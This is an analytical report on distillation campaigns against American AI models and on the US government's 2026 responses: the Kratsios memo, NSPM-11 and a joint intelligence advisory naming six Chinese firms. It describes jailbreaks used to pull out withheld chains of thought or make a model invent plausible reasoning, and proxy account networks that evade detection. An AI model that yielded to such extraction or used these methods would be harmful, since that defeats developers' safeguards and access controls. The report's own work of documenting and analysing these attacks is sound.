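# Federal measures against AI distillation campaigns after the April 2026 Kratsios memo

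## How a distillation campaign works

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is common and mostly uncontroversial, since developers usually apply it to models they own or have permission to use. A distillation campaign is an organized effort to collect a company's model outputs on a large scale, without authorization, to train a rival model. In February 2026 three American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, disclosed that outsiders had been trying to extract their models' abilities this way. On April 23 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told federal agencies in a memo that foreign entities based mainly in China were doing so on an industrial scale. He called the practice "adversarial distillation" and promised American AI companies the government's help against it.

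### From teacher to student

A large language model produces text by estimating, at each point, which word is likely to come next. Its estimates depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In distillation, the developer adjusts the student model's weights until it predicts text like the teacher model's.

Suppose a developer asks the teacher when a train will arrive if it leaves at 9:40 and the trip takes two hours and 35 minutes. The teacher replies that two hours after 9:40 is 11:40, and that another 35 minutes makes 12:15. The developer stores the question and reply as one training example. During training, the student receives the question and assigns a probability to each word of the stored reply. If the student gives one of the teacher's words a low probability, the training program changes the student's weights slightly to raise it. One example has almost no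 effect, but thousands of examples on varied problems can teach the student to work through new arithmetic problems step by step, much as the teacher does.

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University carried out distillation at a realistic scale in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their paper is one of more than 300 Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to developers short of computing power because they can save the answer to an expensive query and train on it repeatedly.

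Distillation predates today's chatbots. Google researchers developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition, as Helen Toner explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and formerly sat on OpenAI's board. Companies routinely distill their own models because large ones are slow and expensive to run, and a small student can keep much of the teacher's skill for much less money. Google's Gemini Flash models, for example, are students of larger Gemini models. Developers also distill to adapt models to specialized fields such as the life sciences. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's nonprofit, lists this as a legitimate use. Academics distill commercial models for research, and Toner notes that the companies largely accept this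 so long as nobody builds a competing product. Kratsios wrote in July 2026 that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

Distillation is also not illegal in itself. The companies object to it as a breach of contract. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing systems, and Google forbids distilling Gemini without permission. Toner left open the harder question of whether such a breach can also be theft of trade secrets.

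Distillation gives a developer training data that can shorten or replace some phases of development, but it does not give them a copy of the teacher model. Copying the model would require the file that holds its weights, which for a leading model probably runs to several terabytes and cannot be obtained by asking the model questions. The distiller still needs a model to train, chips to train it on and engineers who know how. People with knowledge of the matter disagree about how much distillation helps. Toner told the senators in April that the question could not be settled from public information, and thought it unlikely that distillation was the primary reason Chinese developers keep up. By November, a US official was telling Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations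 called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### From access to training

A Chinese developer that wants to use Claude, Anthropic's model, as a teacher cannot buy access openly. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, and in September 2025 it also barred any entity more than half owned by companies headquartered there, wherever that entity operates. Campaigns therefore rely on proxy accounts, which someone opens or rents to hide who is using the model.

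Few distillers need to build up their own stock of such accounts, because others sell them. Zilan Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes the transfer station, a gray-market reseller that runs a server outside China. The server forwards a customer's request to the American company as though it came from the station, then passes the answer back. Merchants supply the station with accounts, and some of its customers resell the access again. Almost nobody runs the whole chain, so when an American company shuts down one operator, the suppliers and customers remain available to the next operator.

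Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues that Anthropic and the White House have both misread this trade by treating it as something a few laboratories designed for extraction. Most of the customers she describes are students, professors, programmers and hobbyists who want a better model than they can legally get, at prices as low as a tenth of the official rate. Her account rests partly on informal conversations and gives no count of users, but Anthropic's findings fit it. In one case, the company found one proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with distillation traffic mixed with unrelated customers' requests. Such a network is harder to defend against than a purpose-built one, because a suspicious account may belong to a laboratory, a student, or a reseller who serves both.

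The station's operator also has a copy of everything that passes through. Chinese developers allege that some operators sell these records as training data, though Qian found no way to verify how often this happens or who buys them. If they do, a laboratory could acquire Claude's answers without prompting Claude itself. Researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security audited 17 proxies and found that many substituted a different model for the one they advertised. A model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37 percent on a medical benchmark, compared with almost 84 percent for the official version, so a distiller who relies on such a proxy may be training on the output of a much weaker model.

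Once it has access, the distiller sends prompts that are less varied than those of ordinary users. They concentrate on abilities that are expensive to develop from scratch, such as writing software, using tools and carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes an example, a request that the model act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. A single request like this is not suspicious, but in a campaign, hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations on it tens of thousands of times.

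A teacher model can supply more than answers. Some distillers have it write tens of thousands of practice problems for the student model to attempt. Others use it to grade the student's work. In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, the student produces its own answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A strong model can therefore teach the student by scoring its answers, without writing any itself.

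The most valuable material for distillation is usually a model's chain of thought, the series of reasoning steps that current models write out before they answer. A student model that trains on these steps can learn a method rather than only a result. Developers therefore withhold the full text; Google, for example, typically gives users a summary. Distillers respond with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce what its developer has told it to withhold. Some jailbreaks try to extract the hidden reasoning itself. Others have the model write a plausible line of reasoning for an answer it has already given. This reasoning may differ from the steps the model actually took, but it can still serve as training data.

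The distiller then filters the answers, because a large collection contains wrong, repetitive and useless ones, and a student will learn from those as readily as from the good ones. Alibaba researchers described a similar process in work published in April 2025. They generated material with two OpenAI models, then refined and scored the responses before training smaller models on them. The training works as in the train example and takes place on the distiller's own computers, where the teacher's owner cannot see it.

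Anthropic argues that this makes illicit distillation a security risk. It trains Claude to refuse help with biological weapons, for instance, and expects a model built by illicit distillation to keep the skills but lose many of the refusals. The Frontier Model Forum says more cautiously that a distiller can copy core capabilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures." This is plausible because a distiller chooses which answers to collect and has no reason to collect refusals. However, Anthropic gave no test results for the models in question, so its claim about them is still a prediction.

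### The disclosures of February 2026

Google and OpenAI came forward first, both on February 12. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported frequent attempts during 2025 to extract Gemini's abilities. One used more than 100,000 prompts to press Gemini to reveal its full reasoning, and the range of questions suggested that the sender wanted to reproduce that reasoning in languages other than English. Google said that its systems recognized the attempt as it happened and protected the internal reasoning, but did not say how much the sender still obtained. Toner later told the Senate committee that Chinese firms were behind the cases at all three American companies, whereas Google's analysts had blamed private companies and researchers around the world without naming a company or country.

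In a letter to the House select committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose R1 model had startled the American industry a year earlier, of collecting the outputs of American models. Just Security quotes the letter as stating that DeepSeek employees wrote code to do this automatically and got around OpenAI's access restrictions through third-party routers, which hid where the requests came from. DeepSeek did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

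Anthropic's disclosure, on February 23, was the most detailed. The company reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed them to three Chinese developers whose campaigns differed greatly in scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), and MiniMax.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate share | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
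| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1% | reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 21% | tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 79% | coding and tool use |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for about one exchange in a hundred, but volume is a poor measure of value. DeepSeek sought chains of thought and grades, which can be worth more per exchange than ordinary answers, and the Shanghai team had trained on only about 5,000 answers. DeepSeek also had Claude answer questions about dissidents and party leaders in ways that would pass Chinese censorship. Anthropic believes this was probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to steer away from such subjects.

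Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. A distiller can therefore switch to newer versions of its target as they are released.

Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attributions, citing network addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The attributions still warrant some caution because Anthropic published them without the underlying records, competes with all three developers, and used the findings in the same text to argue for chip export controls it already supported. OpenAI's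 letter also supports the attribution to DeepSeek, but the February case against the other two developers relies on Anthropic's account.

### Why limits on single accounts fail

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts averages about 670 per account. Anthropic did not report how long the accounts were active or how much a typical customer uses Claude, so there is no official baseline for comparison. Over three months, that would be seven or eight exchanges a day. A student could produce that many, and a programmer whose software calls the model at each step of a task could produce far more.

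The number of exchanges per account varied widely around the average. Moonshot made its 3.4 million exchanges with what Anthropic describes as hundreds of accounts. That is about 3,400 exchanges per account if there were nearly a thousand accounts, and more than 11,000 if there were 300. A per-account limit might have caught some of these accounts. But the other 23,000 or more accounts made some 13 million exchanges, an average of fewer than 600 each.

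If the company caps every account at 100 exchanges a day, a network of 24,000 accounts can still gather 2.4 million answers daily and the full 16 million in a week. To stretch the same collection over a year, the company would have to lower the cap to about two exchanges a day, which would leave it with no product to sell. The distiller can also get around any cap by adding accounts. Bans have the same problem. Anthropic found that a new account replaces each one it closes. Toner warned the senators that measures strict enough to stop distillers are likely to flag legitimate customers as well.

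An analyst can detect a campaign by comparing many accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, showed identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which nobody could have noticed in a single account. But each company sees only its own traffic. If a distiller divides the work equally among Claude, GPT and Gemini, each company sees only a third of the volume. If the distiller uses a payment method only once at each company, none of them sees it repeated. Other firms may hold some of the records, because proxy networks also reach Claude through those firms' cloud platforms.

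In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation campaigns against four American developers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarizes the agencies' view that no single provider can see all of a distributed campaign. Anthropic had already run into this problem in February. For some of its attributions, it drew on industry partners who had seen the same actors behave the same way on their own platforms.

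## What the April 2026 memo promised

In a memo dated April 23, 2026, Kratsios offered the government's help against distillation campaigns. He addressed the memo, NSTM-4, to the heads of federal departments and agencies. It was the first major American response to the developers' complaints, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026).

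Sources disagree about what "NSTM" stands for. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, expands it as "National Security and Technology Memorandum" in *AI Distillation Attacks*. Kratsios's own office lists the series as "National Science and Technology Memoranda" on the White House's *Science* page. The other five memos there deal with research standards, research budgets, nuclear power in space and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. NSTM-4 is therefore one of a series of science policy memos, not a national security directive of the kind presidents sign.

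On April 16 the House select committee on China held a hearing on Chinese theft of American AI. On April 22 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43–0 for the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill to identify and penalize distillers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum that month. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model the day after the memo. China's foreign ministry called the memo's accusations groundless, Asia Times reported. The accusations could complicate President Trump's planned meeting with Xi Jinping in Beijing from May 13 to 15, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

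### The accusation

Kratsios wrote that the government "has information indicating" that foreign entities, "principally based in China," are running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill leading American models. *US Flags Industrial-scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms*, a report by the Indian news agency ANI, quotes the passage in full. According to Kratsios, the campaigns use tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, and use jailbreaks to expose proprietary information.

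Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026) pointed out that Kratsios did not name any company. The only figure in the accusation, tens of thousands of accounts, fits the 24,000 that Anthropic had reported two months earlier. An outsider could not tell whether the government had found campaigns itself or was repeating what the companies had told it. The memo put the government's authority behind the charge but gave the public no new way to check it.

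Kratsios also conceded that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original," though he wrote that they can appear comparable on selected benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, at a fraction of the cost. A distiller can choose to copy the skills that benchmarks measure, so a copy could plausibly score better than it performs in general use. The commercial damage could still be considerable if customers choose models based on scores and price. By November, a US official was making a stronger claim for distillation's importance.

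On safety, Kratsios went further than the Frontier Model Forum, which had warned only that safeguards might be lost in copying. He wrote that distillation lets foreign actors deliberately strip out security protocols and undo the mechanisms that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking." Those terms echo a July 2025 executive order on the AI models federal agencies buy. The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* objects that the administration wants to put its own political messaging into American models and call it neutrality. The closest case made public in February, DeepSeek's prompts about censored subjects, shows an interest in controlling a model's political content, but not anyone removing safeguards against dangerous uses.

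### Where the memo draws the line

Kratsios accepted distillation as a legitimate way to make smaller models, including open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. He objected to models "derived from acts of malicious exploitation" and refused to call them open even when their developers publish the weights. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, but under Kratsios's view they could not defend such models as a contribution to everyone.

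Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects to American laboratories accusing China of theft for using a widely accepted industry technique. The memo acknowledges that the technique is widely accepted, so the two sides disagree about whether governments should get involved when an American company's terms of use are breached.

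Kratsios's commitments set no numerical threshold for "industrial-scale." MiniMax's campaign against Claude would qualify on any reading, but the much smaller attempt on Gemini might not. The commitments also cover only foreign actors, so if an American company secretly distilled a competitor's model, the competitor would have to rely on its contract and the courts.

In July, administration officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and, in the same week, defended open-weight development. Axios reported that separating distillation from open-weight development could let the government act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting the open models that American businesses rely on.

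### The four commitments

Kratsios wrote that "the Trump Administration" would do four things, without saying which part of the administration would do them.

The administration promised to share information with US AI companies about foreign attempts at industrial-scale distillation, including "the tactics employed and actors involved." Only agencies that hold such information can share it, which in practice points to the intelligence agencies, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, existing law has no systematic mechanism for sharing intelligence between the government and the targeted AI companies. Kratsios wrote "information," although several news outlets reported a promise to share intelligence, so an agency can meet the commitment with unclassified findings.

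To keep this promise, an agency would have to tell the companies who is behind a campaign and how it works. A general warning that distillation occurs would not be enough, because the companies had issued that warning themselves in February. The most useful information would be what a company cannot find in its own records, such as the developer behind a group of accounts or a method that distillers have so far used only against a competitor. Kratsios did not define "U.S. AI companies," so it is unclear whether he meant to include the cloud platforms through which some proxy networks reach Claude. He also did not ask the companies to report anything in return, though the House bill would add a voluntary, confidential channel for such reports.

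The memo's shortest commitment is to "enable the private sector to better coordinate against such attacks." The companies are to do the coordinating, so the government's part is to remove whatever prevents them. The main obstacle is antitrust law, since competitors who exchange information risk being accused of collusion. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an April Bloomberg report that uncertainty about antitrust rules was limiting what the companies told one another. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that the federal government could play an important role in helping the laboratories work together.

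The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce antitrust law, so Kratsios's office cannot settle an antitrust question itself. The clearest way to keep the memo's promise would be for the two agencies to state in writing what information AI companies may exchange. They did this for cybersecurity information in 2014, and Congress put a similar protection into law the following year. Inviting the companies to a meeting would help less, because their lawyers would still not know what the companies could safely say there.

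Under the memo, the government is to work with industry on best practices to "identify, mitigate, and remediate" industrial-scale distillation. The three verbs come from cybersecurity. Identifying a campaign means distinguishing it from ordinary traffic, and mitigating it means limiting what the distiller obtains while it is under way. Remediation is harder to apply to distillation. After a computer break-in, the victim can expel the intruder and restore its systems. A company whose model has been distilled can close the accounts involved, but the distiller keeps the answers it has already collected.

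It should be easy to tell whether the government has kept this commitment by checking whether guidance written with the companies exists. But the guidance would be voluntary, so the government could fully keep the commitment without any company changing its defenses.

The memo's commitment on accountability is to "explore a range of measures to hold foreign actors accountable." Officials could literally meet it by discussing penalties and rejecting all of them. A stricter test is whether the government penalizes an identified company. The Commerce Department could do so by restricting exports to it, and the Treasury by blocking its property and transactions. Retired General Paul Nakasone, who led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, told reporters that week that the administration might consider export controls, diplomatic protests and tailored technology restrictions, according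 to Defense One. The memo's wording would cover any of these measures, though they differ greatly in severity.

### Legal force

The memo, NSTM-4, took effect on the day Kratsios issued it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, but it did not change anyone's legal obligations. It is a policy statement from an adviser to the president. An executive order, by contrast, carries the president's signature and can direct agencies to act, while a regulation binds companies and the public and normally requires authority from Congress. The memo does not make distillation an offense or require AI companies to do anything, and a company cannot sue if the government never gives it any information. Kratsios's office also cannot order the National Security Agency to release intelligence or the Commerce Department to restrict a company's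 access to American technology.

The four commitments also have no deadline, lead agency, budget or reporting duty. Kratsios could have asked for more, as the next memo in the series shows. *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), issued in July, sets the government's research priorities for the 2028 budget. It is numbered both as NSTM-5 and in the memo series of the Office of Management and Budget, which Russell Vought runs and which reviews every agency's budget request. The accompanying announcement, the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026), requires research agencies to submit an action plan within 90 days and to work the budget guidance into their requests. An agency head who ignores those instructions misses a deadline and may lose funding, but ignoring the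 distillation commitments would have neither consequence.

The force of NSTM-4 is political. Kratsios wrote on behalf of the administration and said the commitments followed from its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which calls for stopping adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment." This gave willing agencies a reason to use powers they already had. Just Security argued that they did not need to wait for Congress. It said the State Department could approach allies and Beijing, Commerce and the Treasury could consider their existing penalties, and intelligence agencies could work with the developers on detection.

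### What critics found missing

IAPS welcomed the memo as a meaningful first step but found three gaps in it. The first was that Kratsios did not connect his campaign against distillation to the export controls that limit China's supply of advanced chips, which distillers need for training. IAPS cited DeepSeek's V4, which the company reportedly trained in China on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and which IAPS thought probably also relied on distillation. It asked the Commerce Department to consider the risk of distillation when deciding which chips and chipmaking equipment may go to countries of concern.

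The cybersecurity writer Tom Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, made the same complaint more bluntly. He thought the promised actions were reasonable and likely to make some difference, but too similar to the measures that had failed during two decades of Chinese intellectual property theft. He considers chip restrictions the government's strongest tool. His evidence was again V4, whose release was delayed after DeepSeek failed to train it on Huawei's chips and went back to Nvidia's. The delay supports his point that chips are a real constraint, but it is weak evidence about distillation in particular.

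Tighter chip controls could also make distillation more attractive. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, told the April 16 hearing that Chinese laboratories copy American models because they lack the chips to develop their own. If he is right, a chip shortage gives them more reason to collect answers from American models, though it also limits how much they can do with those answers. Chip controls would then be a poor substitute for defenses against distillation. They would work best alongside those defenses, which is how Uren presented them.

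Uren suspected that Kratsios left out chips because a quarrel over export controls could have upset the talks at the coming summit. This guess is reasonable, since both chip controls and intellectual property theft were on the agenda. Chan also thought Trump might not want to antagonize Xi before the visit.

The second omission IAPS identified is the use of chips outside China. A Chinese developer can rent computing time in a data center abroad, and controls on shipments to China do not prevent this. IAPS argued that such rentals can support distillation directly and can also free a developer's scarce domestic chips for other work. It wanted the Commerce Department to consider these rentals too.

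IAPS also criticized Kratsios for giving no detail about how the government would hold anyone accountable. It wanted the White House to state publicly which legal powers agencies would use and how they would enforce them. It had already recommended two: the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which exports need a license, and the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which provides for sanctions over significant theft of trade secrets. Using the 2022 act would require the government to treat distillation as trade secret theft. Toner had left open before the Senate whether distillation qualifies, and IAPS proposed that Congress state in the House bill that it does.

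Just Security defended the open-ended wording, arguing that flexibility helps when a penalty is meant to change a company's behavior. The government can postpone the penalty, make it depend on what the company does next, or trade it for concessions in diplomatic talks. A law that imposed sanctions automatically would rule out all three. If the Chinese laboratories stop using fraudulent accounts and make commitments that the United States can verify, the administration could decline to escalate.

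This is a good argument against automatic sanctions, but IAPS had asked the government to say which penalties it might use, not to commit to imposing them. The bargaining that Just Security describes also depends on a record of evidence, named companies and a credible threat. The House bill would supply all three through a formal assessment, a public list of offenders and sanctions that the president may impose. Kratsios's memo had none of the three. A day later, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. The three companies still had no indication of what penalty they might face or how to avoid it.

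## What intelligence the government has shared

Kratsios promised in April 2026 that the government would tell American AI companies about distillation campaigns, but he did not say which agency would do it. President Trump gave several officials that job in June, when he signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum on AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. The government then publicly accused Moonshot AI in July and six Chinese companies in September.

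### The order to protect American models

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has the authority that the April memo lacked, because the president signed it and gave named officials deadlines. Most of it concerns how agencies buy and use AI, but one paragraph directs the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days, a deadline that fell in October. The partnerships are to help secure the most advanced American AI, "including from malicious distillation attacks." The NSA is to work through its AI Security Center, which it set up in 2023, and the officials must consult the president's assistant for science and technology, a post Kratsios also holds.

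The officials must form partnerships, but Trump let them decide what the partnerships involve. A partnership "may include" sharing threat intelligence. It may also consist of joint exercises that attack a model to find its weaknesses, help with vetting employees, security research, better protection for data centers, or technical support like that given to defense contractors. The support for contractors suggests how intelligence sharing could work, since the NSA already gives them unpublished threat intelligence. But an agency could comply by helping a company with background checks, without sharing any intelligence.

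Trump addressed NSPM-11 to the director of the FBI, among others, but gave the bureau no task by name. GovExec (2026) reported that the memorandum calls on agencies such as the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies. The memorandum applies that phrase to the whole "national security enterprise," which includes both agencies. The stated purpose of these relationships is to get advanced models to government staff without delay, so an FBI office could follow the instruction without warning a developer about a distiller.

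The Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence agencies, is one of the four officials responsible for the partnerships. The director must also give priority to collecting and analyzing information on foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness. This work could produce the information the companies most lack, such as what happens inside a Chinese laboratory. However, Trump named only allies and partner countries as outside recipients of the findings. Before a finding can reach a company, officials must decide to release it and remove anything that would reveal how they obtained it.

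Trump also ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, one of which is that no supplier may be able to switch off an AI system the military depends on. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year for certain reasons, including sharing threat intelligence.

### Confidential briefings

The paragraph on partnerships does not require agencies to announce them or to report what they share. NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues," due within 90 days. Officials could therefore have briefed every major American developer on distillation without any public record. After the April memo, the trade magazine Security Management asked the White House for more details about the threat and its work with the private sector, but received no reply.

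Kratsios had promised that the government would share information with companies, but it is easier to document what companies gave the government. In February, Anthropic said that it was passing technical indicators, such as signs of coordinated accounts, to other laboratories, cloud providers and "relevant authorities." Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on eight months of cases, says the company again shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. Companies have reasons not to disclose government briefings, which may come with secrecy conditions and may concern campaigns the companies failed to notice.

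### The accusation against Moonshot

On July 22, Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's recently released model Fable to develop Kimi K3. He wrote that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models, which let it switch quickly between several methods of access to avoid detection, and alleged that it had used restricted Nvidia chips. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* quotes the post at length and notes that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* says he published no evidence. Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment.

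Moonshot had released K3 the week before and ranked it behind only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The model's strength explains the alarm in Washington but does not show how Moonshot achieved it. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and that some credited K3's technical innovations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, made similar claims that week, according to Axios. They may all have been relying on the same information. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was more cautious, saying it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT.

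Anthropic's records could show suspicious accounts sending requests to Fable, but not the platform that Kratsios alleged existed inside Moonshot. If he was right, the government probably had another source, perhaps intercepted communications, an insider or documents that Moonshot had left exposed. He may have had good reason not to identify the source, but without that information outsiders could not tell whether the claim was well supported or a guess.

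The timing is compatible with distillation but limits how much K3 could have learned from Fable. Fable was so new that Moonshot could have used its answers only late in K3's development, probably after the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Distilled answers can be very useful at that point, improving how a model reasons or writes software, but they would not account for what it had already learned.

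Later company disclosures support parts of the accusation. Anthropic reported in September that one of its distillation cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. It had seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, so Fable was the likely target. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. Two American developers have now accused Moonshot, but neither disclosure establishes how much of K3's performance came from Fable.

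### The six companies named in September

On September 8, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, AA26-251A. It was the closest the government had come in public to keeping Kratsios's promise to share information. The advisory cites both his memo and NSPM-11, according to SecureWorld, although NSPM-11 gives a distillation task by name to only one of the three agencies, the NSA. The agencies marked the advisory TLP:CLEAR, which means anyone may pass it on. They use stricter labels for material meant for particular recipients, so they may have shared more than the public text.

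In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens, the words and word fragments that models process, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The targets were versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. The table uses the agencies' names for the models, some of which are imprecise. The entry for Z.AI also draws on SecureWorld's account.

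| Company | Period | American models named | Skills sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews; GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Mini, GPT-4 Nano, GPT-5; Grok 4 | legal work, rule-driven software tasks, writing with chain-of-thought drafts, multi-step tasks with tools, answering questions, coaching, creative and occupational writing |
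| Moonshot AI | since at least mid-2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 Thinking, Opus 4.1, Fable 5; GPT-5 (also Codex and Pro), GPT-4o (also mini), GPT-3, GPT-oss-20b; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Image; Nano Banana; Grok Code Fast-1 | software engineering, math, reinforcement learning, training on example answers |
| Alibaba | late 2025 | Claude-4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | software engineering, customer service dialogue, creating images and characters, combining training methods |
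| MiniMax | late 2025 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4, Claude Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro | chain-of-thought reasoning, software engineering, reinforcement learning, training on example answers |
| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5; GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 (also Codex), GPT-5 Pro and Mini | coding, multi-step tasks with tools |
| Z.AI | by mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | chain-of-thought reasoning |

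The agencies also say which Chinese models benefited from the data: DeepSeek's R1 and V3, Alibaba's Qwen family, MiniMax's M2 and StepFun's Step 4. They say Moonshot drew on GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and on "significant" Fable 5 data for K3. The K3 claim repeats Kratsios's July accusation, and the agencies don't give an amount.

According to the agencies, MiniMax staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for their own software development and added instructions to its input that identified the tool as a MiniMax product. MiniMax may have done this because a model trained on Claude's answers can learn to call itself Claude, which would embarrass the company selling it.

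### Whether distillation is the core of their development

The agencies claim that distillation is the "critical core" of how the six companies develop AI, rather than a supplement. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale alone cannot establish it. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion distilled tokens would be less than a thousandth of that. The comparison does not refute the agencies either, because distilled answers are far more useful per token than ordinary text. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without the distilled data and comparing the results.

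Anthropic reported research in September showing that distillation can significantly improve programming, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. This is good reason to think the campaigns were worth the effort, but Anthropic did not measure how much they contributed to any Chinese model's ability. The agencies' claim also goes further than Toner did in April, when she told the senators she thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up.

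The agencies also call DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data that DeepSeek obtained through distillation. According to Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the figure helped persuade markets that a leading model could be built cheaply. DeepSeek's technical report had already stated that the figure covers only the final training and excludes earlier research and experiments. The agencies are right that it is a poor measure of what V3 cost to develop, but they gave no estimate of what the distilled data would add.

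### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

The agencies write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness." This claim is limited, because a government can know what its companies are doing without ordering, paying for or helping with it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* goes further, describing the practice as one that Beijing tacitly encourages but does not direct. SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory.

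"Likely" also has a set meaning in American intelligence analysis, a probability of 55 to 80 percent. If the agencies used the word in that sense, they allowed at least a one in five chance that Beijing did not know. It is unclear from the phrase when Beijing would have known. By April 2026 Chinese officials knew at least of the accusations, since they were publicly rejecting them. It would be more serious if they had known of DeepSeek's campaign in late 2024.

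### What outsiders can check

The agencies published conclusions without the data behind them. They attributed the activity without identifying accounts, reproducing traffic or explaining how they connected requests to a particular company. In February, Anthropic had at least described the kinds of records it used. According to SecureWorld, the agencies relied partly on what companies had disclosed. Where the advisory matches Anthropic's findings, the agencies may be repeating those findings rather than confirming them independently.

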